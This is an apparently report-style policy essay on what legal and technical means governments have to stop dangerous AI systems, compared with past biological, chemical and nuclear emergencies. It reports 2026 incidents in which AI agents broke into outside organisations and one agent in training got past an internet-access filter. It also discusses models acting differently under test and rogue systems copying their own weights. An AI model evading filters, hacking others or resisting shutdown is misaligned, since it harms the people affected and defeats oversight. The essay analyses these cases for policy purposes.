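Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a different, voluntary approach to frontier models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars using its testing section as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

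The June directive appears to contradict that clause but does not, because the clause limits only its own section and another provision preserves the powers Congress has already given federal agencies. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence under export law for a model that needed none under the order. American officials have a strong power they can use quickly if they can describe a danger as one of foreign access. They have no equally obvious power over a wholly domestic danger, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) points out that any general regulation would have to come from Congress.

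The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department, does part of the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it examine their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. These agreements are valuable because a government that has never examined a model is unlikely to judge an emergency involving it well. However, they don't let CAISI block a model's release.

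The accord that Trump signed with six AI companies on 29 September is voluntary too. It fits on one page and sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for hacking and for biological and chemical dangers.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes what doesn't.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
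- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that each company picks its own auditor, since the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January deadline.

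If the companies keep to these dates, the accord could prevent some accidents. An auditor who had read OpenAI's monitoring alerts in June might have questioned the decision to let the test continue. But all four layers are either part of the company or paid for by it, so a board could overrule its own advisers and continue with a dangerous model without breaking any law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into legislation. Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of the same principles.

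In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's new official term for AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Crowell & Moring list the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office as its other leaders. They had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, making the report due at the start of February 2027. The force will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* adds that Clayton's duties include planning responses to AI-enabled threats. Such a plan would be useful because officials would at least know whom to contact. But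 the force coordinates agencies, and a president cannot give it new powers over companies by announcing it.

A separate Justice Department task force targets people who misuse AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as coordinating investigations and prosecutions of foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Prosecutors have ample legal authority to act against a group planning an attack, whether or not it uses AI, but they have difficulty finding the group in time.

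The US government can also fall back on general emergency powers, which Congress wrote for other dangers. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president may close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. A president could perhaps call an AI system that attacked the power grid a threat of war, but that argument would be harder to make if the system came from a California company and no foreign state was involved. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block many transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad. In a real catastrophe, lawyers could probably find a legal basis for an order, and most companies would obey first and sue later. But officials could spend the first day of a fast-moving emergency working out which statute to cite.

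### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the most explicit power to take a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, those that can do a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangers its staff have missed.

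The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the kind of authority Anthropic said in June that it wanted, a power to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and technically grounded process. But the process takes time, because the Commission normally talks to the developer before it demands anything, and the Act sets no emergency timetable. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it. A fine is a strong incentive for a company that expects to stay in business, but it does not shut down the model. Withdrawing the model from the European market also leaves it running in Virginia or Texas.

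Britain has technical expertise but no matching legal power. Its AI Security Institute is among the most experienced testers of frontier models in any government, but it relies on developers' permission to test them. The government's update on AI policy in September listed no frontier AI bill. In an emergency, ministers could turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is inadequate. These regulations can ban activities and allow the state to seize or destroy property, but they lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Ministers can also have the communications regulator suspend a network provider on grounds of public safety or national security. These powers are strong over data centres in Britain, but most of the computers that run the leading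 American models are outside the country.

Chinese officials have broader powers and face less opposition when they use them. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for public services that could influence opinion, and authorities can suspend services that break the rules. The Cybersecurity Law allows officials, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), to restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. The state has shown that it can carry out such an order. After riots in July 2009, it cut off most of Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, from the wider internet for about ten months. The shutdown also shows that governments can use such powers for purposes other than stopping a dangerous AI system.

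| | Powers aimed at AI models | Reserve powers for an emergency | What the AI rules leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary testing; export controls on particular models | Closing communications facilities in war or under threat of war | Compulsory approval of training, internal use or release |
| European Union | Information, evaluation, restriction, withdrawal and recall | Mostly with the member states | Research and development before a model reaches the market |
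| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models; voluntary testing | Temporary regulations; suspension of network providers | Everything, until Parliament passes a law |
| China | Assessment and suspension of public services | Restricting networks in a particular area | Systems that a developer does not offer to the public |

The last column shows that these very different systems share a gap, because their rules for AI models, where they exist, concentrate on release, as rules for medicines and cars do. An AI agent with an internet connection can do harm before release, as OpenAI's prototype did at Hugging Face, whereas a drug still in the laboratory hurts few people outside it. Ordinary criminal and computer-security law still applies to such an agent's owners, but mostly after the harm has happened.

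### Switching it off

How hard it is to stop an AI system depends mainly on where its parameters are stored. Parameters are the numbers set during training, and the model cannot run without them. Most AI agents are programs that send requests to a model on the developer's own servers. If the developer blocks those requests, the agent can make no new decisions, even if it has already broken into fifty companies. The Hugging Face agents seem to have worked this way, so OpenAI could have halted them at any time if it had known they were its own.

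After stopping the model, defenders would still have work to do. An agent may have left behind ordinary software that keeps running on its own, which defenders have to find and remove. It may also have stolen passwords or the digital keys that let programs use each other's services, and defenders have to identify and cancel these.

The problem is much harder if somebody has copied the parameters, or the system has copied them itself. Copying takes surprisingly little time. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which fill roughly one terabyte at one byte each. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre, the whole model could move in under 15 minutes:

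8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

Finding the copy could take far longer. Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it can use as much electricity as a city. Running one copy of a finished model may take only one or two of the many thousands of servers in a commercial data centre, drawing perhaps 20 kilowatts. The cloud company that owns the servers knows which account it bills, but it may not know what the customer is running, or that someone else is using the account with stolen credentials.

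Once investigators have found the machine, cutting it off is easy if its owner cooperates. Cutting the mains supply from outside is less reliable, because data centres have backup batteries and generators. Closing a whole site or region would also disrupt everyone else who depends on it. When one cluster of Amazon data centres in Virginia had a fault in October 2025, banks, messaging services and government websites on both sides of the Atlantic stopped working for much of a day.

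Governments have some practice in removing hostile programs from other people's computers. In August 2024 the FBI obtained the first of nine court warrants to delete PlugX, spying software that hackers backed by the Chinese state had spread around the world. By early January it had cleaned about 4,258 computers in the United States. French investigators had made this possible by finding that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so the FBI only had to send the command. An AI system that was trying to survive would be unlikely to have such a command. PlugX also stayed much the same during the roughly five-month operation, while an AI system might change.

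International operations can also work, but their results may not last. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to break into organisations. Police later used those servers to send software that removed Emotet from victims' machines, but the network was back by November. Emotet's servers were in countries willing to help, and seizing them would have been much harder in a state that saw an advantage in keeping them running.

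When nobody can find every copy of a dangerous AI system, the remaining options are drastic. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined three of them in 2025 and found none reliable. The first is a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Covering the United States alone would take dozens of explosions, and they might not destroy the right computers. The second is a global shutdown of the internet. This would need cooperation from many operators, because the network has no central switch, and it would cut off the people organising the response. The third is to use other AI programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. This might do less damage, but nobody has shown that it works, and these programs could also get out of control.

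A shutdown within one country is more feasible. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country went offline in well under a day. The order was easy to carry out because Egypt had only a few large providers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated the direct cost of the five-day shutdown at about $90 million or more, and a richer economy that runs more of its business online would lose far more. Disconnecting a country also does not stop a copy of the AI system already running elsewhere.

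Most of these problems are easier to solve before an emergency. In a 2025 study of emergency preparedness for loss of control, another RAND team, led by Elika Somani, recommended that governments and developers agree beforehand on what counts as a warning sign, who must hear about it and how to contain the system. Such agreements deal with the part of the response that officials can shorten most. If data centre operators already know which official can order them to disconnect a customer, and how to check that the order is real, they can save hours.

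The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two practice exercises in 2024 with other agencies and AI companies, the second with about 150 participants. It used the lessons in a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and government can share information about attacks on AI systems. The guide might have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face share what they knew sooner in July 2026. But it is voluntary and mostly covers people attacking AI systems, not AI systems that resist being turned off.

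RAND has run an exercise closer to that danger, in which players acted as senior American officials after deadly cyberattacks in Los Angeles. They did not know at first whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI system was responsible, and the response they favored depended heavily on which it was. Real officials would also find it hard to choose a response before they knew the source, since threatening retaliation might deter a state but would be pointless against a runaway program.

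Governments can't use most of these measures on open-weight models, because everyone who downloads one has a complete copy that works without the developer's servers. Meta could do little in March 2023 when somebody leaked LLaMA, which it had meant to share only with approved researchers. It sent takedown notices to websites, but people had already shared the files through a network with no central server. People who have a model's files can sometimes remove its safeguards too. Later that year, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

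Legal authority is little help once a model's weights are public. The European Commission could order a developer to stop offering an open-weight model, and websites would remove the official copy, but copies people had already downloaded would remain. American export rules generally exempt technology that is already public. A letter like the one Anthropic received on 12 June would have had no comparable effect on a model that thousands of strangers had already downloaded. Governments could still press cloud companies not to run the model, which would inconvenience a small group without its own hardware. Beyond that, they would have to guard against the harm it helps people do.

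### Who stopped in 2026

Developers themselves made the most important pauses in AI development in 2026. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations, wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

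OpenAI halted some of its work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI shut down that training run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as web browsers. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

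On one reading, government action was not needed. The companies understood their systems better than any official did, noticed what had gone wrong, and accepted costly delays despite fierce competition. An official who had ordered the same pauses would have had to rely on the same engineers for advice. The June directive is also some evidence that Washington can compel a company when it wants to, so it may have sensibly chosen not to intervene in September because the companies were already pausing.

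On the other reading, government action was not available. No American agency had a clear statutory power to stop a training run, and European and Chinese rules on AI models would not ordinarily have applied to an unreleased model. Officials also depended on the companies to tell them what had happened. If OpenAI had decided in August to keep training, the US government would have had to persuade it to stop, stretch the export rules to cover the training, or declare an emergency.

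The second reading fits the facts better, though not completely. Export controls could have hindered OpenAI by cutting off its foreign staff. But no federal agency is publicly known to have given OpenAI an order like the one to Anthropic, even though OpenAI's agents had actually broken into other organisations, while the case against Fable rested on what users might do with it. The administration was also reluctant to acquire stronger powers. An earlier draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, was among those who lobbied against that draft, and he called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" (CyberScoop, *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*). Trump had delayed signing because he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China (CBS News, *Trump signs AI executive order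 to give government early look*). When the accord was signed in September, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The administration was more willing to act against Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) describes the June directive as the latest in a series of actions against it. Nothing proves that the dispute caused the directive. But when officials can act without publishing their evidence or following a set procedure, outsiders cannot easily tell a safety decision from a punishment, and other companies may learn to stay on good terms with the White House instead of making their models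 safer.

On the day that Trump signed his order, OpenAI called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, reports The Decoder, which adds that such a rule would also favour large, well-funded firms. AI companies had practical reasons to doubt that voluntary restraint would last. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer promised to stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Companies that coordinate a slowdown also face legal risk. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits against AI companies for allegedly agreeing to "pace" development. A government that wanted all the companies to pause together could remove that risk by requiring the pause or exempting it from antitrust law.

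A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to start again. When OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August, nobody outside the company had to agree that the August problems were fixed. The agent got past the internet filter 23 days later. That does not prove that OpenAI resumed too early, since no pause can remove every fault and the company caught this one. But a developer short of money, or convinced that a rival was about to overtake it, could have made the same decision on much weaker evidence.

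## How governments handled biological, chemical and reactor dangers

The AI incidents of 2026 did little damage, so nobody can learn from them how governments behave when thousands of lives are at risk. Governments have faced such risks before, from nerve gas, germs and a burning reactor. Some of these dangers came from a cult, some from a state that broke its promises, and some from accidents. These roughly correspond to private misuse of AI, misuse by those who govern, and loss of control.

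### What the police knew about Aum Shinrikyo

On 27 June 1994, nine months before Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, members of the cult sprayed the gas from a truck in Matsumoto, about 100 miles west of Tokyo. They sprayed for about ten minutes, aiming at three judges who were about to rule in a land case against the cult. The judges fell ill and the court postponed its decision. Eight people eventually died. The police first suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home.

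Within a month, the prefectural police had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to one of Aum's front companies, according to Schreiber's *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?* (2026). On 9 July a strong smell spread from the cult's compound near Mount Fuji and reportedly killed plants. Officers went there but did not pursue the matter after the cult refused to let them in, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). In October a detective posing as a hiker gathering wild vegetables took soil from around the compound, and on 16 November police chemists found sarin residue in it.

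The subway attack came 124 days later. Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation at the National Police Agency, explained the delay in a 2025 book (reviewed by Nippon.com in *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*). Senior officers feared that raiding a sarin plant would kill their own men. Only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction, and the agency wanted Tokyo's elite investigators, who could not join because Aum had committed no known crime in the capital. The police also needed protective suits from the Defence Agency and had to consult prosecutors. In February 1995 the cult kidnapped a notary's office manager in Tokyo, who died in captivity. The Tokyo police could then join the investigation, and they set a raid for 22 March. Aum apparently found out and released the sarin two days before the raid, as a diversion. Six of its followers were serving in the Tokyo police,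 and one of them may have warned it.

Some of these reasons were defensible. Japan did not make it a crime to manufacture sarin until April 1995, after the attack. But the warrant for the March raid was for the kidnapping, not the gas, and families had been complaining to the police about kidnappings by Aum since 1989. A Japanese defence academic told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that the government had overlooked the cult's weapons for more than five years. The police had detected the danger by November 1994 at the latest, but they lost the next four months deciding how to respond and preparing to act.

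More than 5,800 people injured in the subway attack later received compensation, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* by PSIA, Japan's domestic intelligence agency. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate investigators that tens of thousands could have died if Aum had made purer sarin and spread it better. The police may deserve some credit for preventing a higher death toll. The cult seems to have dismantled its spray truck after officers visited in July 1994, fearing that they would return and find it, so its members had to release the sarin in Tokyo by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas.

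Aum had also tried biological weapons, and in June 1993 it released anthrax from its Tokyo headquarters. About 100 neighbours complained of the smell, but the authorities learned what it was only after the subway attack. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts* that repeated failure did not deter the cult. A group whose failures go unnoticed can keep trying, which raises its chance of eventually succeeding. Once the police acted, they carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 people in under six months. Even then, members planted cyanide devices in Tokyo stations in May and July.

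### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union hid a far larger biological weapons programme for almost two decades. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Convention defines a weapon by its purpose, so a state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The early steps of both can look the same.

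The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate to check compliance. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments have since added voluntary measures and annual declarations that are politically but not legally binding. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, still describes verification as the missing layer.

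Soviet leaders decided to expand their biological weapons programme at some point between 1969 and 1971, according to Zilinskas (2016), whose *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* draws on interviews with scientists from the programme. They were therefore already doing what the Convention forbade when they signed it. The programme's scientists worked to make smallpox deadlier and plague resistant to antibiotics, and they found a way to mass-produce the Marburg virus. Besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and factories took part under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which passed for a pharmaceutical organisation. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one, and very few officials had clearance to know about it.

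The lack of inspection also made honest conduct hard to believe. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and reporters watched the army destroy its stocks. When Soviet officials toured the former laboratories in 1972, they complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the Americans were carrying on in secret, and the scientists had no way to check. Zilinskas thinks this distrust helped those who wanted a bigger programme, though they had other motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, needed money for genetic engineering and supposedly remarked that the Party would pay for one weapon but not for ten drugs.

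The secret nearly came out in April 1979. Anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk on 2 April, and at least 66 people who breathed them in died. Civilian health officials responded well. They had confirmed anthrax by 11 April, began sending patients to one hospital the next day, gave antibiotics to patients' households, and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But official posters blamed infected meat, and the KGB confiscated the medical records. Some victims fell ill more than a month after the leak. Doctors could have given antibiotics to everyone downwind if the army had told them at once where the spores came from, and this might have saved many of the victims.

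Foreign governments received no official notice of the outbreak. The first report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that American analysts then went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the laboratory. They had had the images for months without understanding them. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Convention, but the Soviet government again blamed contaminated meat and kept investigators out. Independent experts could not settle the matter from abroad. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

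Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him into Sverdlovsk in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports where each victim spent the daytime during the first week of April. Nearly all had been in a strip about four kilometres long that began at the laboratory, and animals had died in villages along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew along that line for most of 2 April but rarely did so during the rest of the month. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter.

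The size of the programme was revealed by defectors rather than inspections. One senior scientist defected in 1989 and Alibek followed in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation that year and promised American and British experts access to the military laboratories, but his defence ministry never let them in. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again denied having had an offensive programme. The United States had suspected cheating since 1980, but it could not prove it or force anyone to stop.

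Governments later tried to add inspections to the Convention. The United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats while exposing company secrets and those of its own defensive research. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes how, that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate with less than two hours of a review conference left. The US objection to inspections had some merit, because a vessel that grows bacteria for vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. But in Iraq, where the Security Council had imposed much stronger inspections after the 1991 war, UN inspectors found that the government had imported tens of tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria and could not account for much of it. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced germs for weapons.

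### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After almost seven years, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins had been helping the FBI to analyse the spores. Genetic tests had linked the spores to a flask in his care.

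If the FBI was right, the attacker was already past the locks, guards and background checks. This insider problem arises because a laboratory that develops defences against a germ has to give its experts the germ, and one of them can take a small amount without anyone noticing. More than 100 people may have had access to material from that flask. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who reviewed Ivins's medical records found that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The government responded to the letters by spending much more on biodefence, which put dangerous germs in more laboratories and gave more people access to them.

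No court tested the case, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which the FBI had asked to review its science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the validation and statistics behind the tests. The FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence, such as Ivins's unusual late-night hours in the laboratory, but some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores there unnoticed. Investigators had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government reached a settlement with him worth $5.8 million. If the FBI was wrong about Ivins too, the person who posted the letters was never caught.

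### Duties to warn other countries

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government knew within hours and began evacuating the nearest town the next afternoon, but it told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radioactive material on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The staff suspected their own reactor but found nothing wrong with it. They and other Swedish experts then worked out from the isotopes and the wind that the source was in the Soviet Union. Moscow first denied to Swedish diplomats that there had been an accident, then announced it on television that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

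Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months. A government must notify states that may be affected "forthwith" if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for safety in another state. It can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the quantity and make-up of the release, the weather, and any measures to protect the public. Each member names a contact point for other governments. The Convention sets no penalty for failing to report, and the government that had the accident judges whether it is serious enough to report. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional.

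The system has worked best for states that wanted to use it. Japan reported to the IAEA from the first day of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the agency passed the reports on. Still, the plant's operator took two months to acknowledge that fuel had melted, and South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106, but no government admitted to releasing it. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts reaching other countries were small enough that Russia may not have been required to report a release. After an explosion at a Russian weapons test site in August 2019, several monitoring stations inside Russia stopped sending data to the international network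 used to detect nuclear tests.

Governments agreed on a stricter rule for disease in the International Health Regulations of 2005, partly because China had concealed the first months of the SARS outbreak in 2002 and 2003. A state should assess an urgent event within 48 hours, and then has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event might become an international emergency. It must notify the WHO if at least two of four conditions are met: the impact is serious, the event is unusual, it could spread abroad, and other countries might restrict trade or travel. The WHO may also act on press reports and other unofficial sources, and a state that it questions should send a first reply within 24 hours.

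The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a notice on the city health commission's website and from an online disease-alert service. It asked China for information on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an international emergency, and the WHO declared one on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency at the earlier meeting. It also found that Chinese authorities could have applied health measures more forcefully in January. Its most damaging finding was that most governments waited through February to see what would happen, even though all of them had a formal warning by 30 January. A separate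 committee that reviewed the International Health Regulations thought the rules broadly sound and blamed governments for not following them, especially the duty to prepare.

Reporting a danger openly can also harm the state that reports it. South Africa reported the omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Bans like these give governments a reason to wait for another test before reporting the next danger.

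The same health institutions have also stopped outbreaks. In July 2014, a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of well over ten million people. Doctors kept him in hospital despite pressure to let him go. Nigeria moved staff from its polio programme and traced nearly 900 contacts, and the outbreak ended with 20 cases and eight deaths. Nigerian officials already had trained people and an emergency centre. Ebola patients are also usually infectious only once they look ill, which gives contact tracers time they did not have with Covid.

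### Destroying the chemical arsenals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has the best record. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly Russian and American. On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American sarin rocket, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. The United States finished 11 years after its extended deadline, mainly because building safe plants and persuading nearby residents to accept them took so long.

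The Chemical Weapons Convention required each state to declare what weapons it held and where. Inspectors from the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), then visited the depots, checked the inventory, and sealed or tagged what they found. They stayed at the destruction plants while the plants were running, so they could track munitions from storage to destruction. The Convention also covers civilian industry. It lists chemicals that can serve as weapons or ingredients, and a factory that handles more than a set quantity must declare it and may have to admit inspectors. This partly solves the problem of ingredients that have both peaceful and military uses, which negotiators on biological weapons failed to solve.

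If a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects that another has a hidden site, it can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. Governments may fear that the inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

Syria's case showed how much the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on states declaring all their weapons. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. An international operation removed them within a year, during a civil war, and destroyed some of them aboard an American ship. This took a large arsenal away from the government. But in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the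 UN and the OPCW held the government responsible. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical that states can keep for peaceful purposes. OPCW staff questioned Syria's declaration for years without getting full answers. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, several times the number Syria had declared.

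### Which of these advantages carry over to AI

Chemical disarmament was feasible because the weapons were bulky, were kept in a limited number of places, and were open to inspection under a treaty. People outside Moscow's control could measure the fallout from Chernobyl. AI has some of these features, but they vary between the models, the data centers that house them, and any copies that get out.

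| Feature that helped | Models held by their developer | Large data centres | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few sites | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes | No |
| Visible materials | No | Yes: chips, power and cooling | No |
| Inspection rights | Limited, and mostly for released models | Feasible, but few exist | Useless until somebody finds the copy |
| Outside detection | Only when a model affects outsiders | Of the building, not of its purpose | Only when somebody uses them |

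Data centres most resemble the chemical depots. Satellites can photograph them, electricity companies know how much power they draw, and an inspector could count the chips. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, since training a model to design vaccines may look much like training one to design toxins. Governments could borrow the chemical treaty's solution and require declarations above a set amount of computation. But developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation, whereas a tonne of ingredient yields about as much sarin today as it did in 1997. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, and more ordinary businesses would gradually have to make declarations.

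If a developer still holds a model, officials at least know which company to visit, and they can run the model to see what it does. They would face the problem that the biological treaty left unsolved, because the skill that finds software flaws to repair also finds flaws to exploit. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. An engineer at the company could copy the model's weights (its parameters) and leave the original in place, much as a scientist could take spores from a flask without emptying it.

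A copied set of weights is more like a frozen germ culture than a stockpile, because a single copy is enough to start again. Zilinskas worries for this reason about the cultures and recipes that Russia presumably still keeps. Weights are easier to use in one respect, since running a model mainly takes hardware, while growing a germ into a weapon takes skilled laboratory work. An inspector can confirm that a rocket is gone by watching it burn, but watching a developer delete a file doesn't show whether other copies exist. The methods used to inspect chemical weapons help only because running thousands of copies at once takes a large amount of hardware, which is easier to find than a file.

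Outsiders can detect some AI incidents, as Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl. But the Swedes could work out where the radiation came from within a day, while Hugging Face could not tell whose AI agent had attacked it in July 2026. Outsiders have nothing to detect when an AI system acts only inside its developer's network.

The older checks apply almost unchanged when misuse of AI still requires physical materials. A future cult could learn from a model how to make purer sarin, but it would still have to buy the ingredients, and Japanese police traced Aum's purchases within a month. Germs leave fewer purchases to trace because they can be grown from a small sample. Hospitals and laboratories could still recognise an unusual disease if AI had helped someone make it, just as doctors in Wuhan recognised Covid-19 as unusual in December 2019, but governments would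 have to act on the warning faster than most did in February 2020.

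## How command over nuclear weapons is kept in check

Governments have taken more care over nuclear weapons than over any germ, gas or reactor, so Buccino and others naturally cite the nuclear record when they argue that familiar institutions can manage AI. That record includes 77 years without nuclear war since a second country tested a bomb, but also several false alarms from systems meant to warn of an attack.

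### Always and never

According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called these requirements the always/never dilemma, because a safeguard that serves one usually weakens the other. Requiring a code from Washington stops a rogue officer from firing, but it also stops a loyal one if an attack has destroyed Washington. Governments are unwilling to give up "always" because strategists typically think that deterrence depends on retaliation being certain, even after a surprise attack, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, concludes that the military commands "have been asked to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced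 in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

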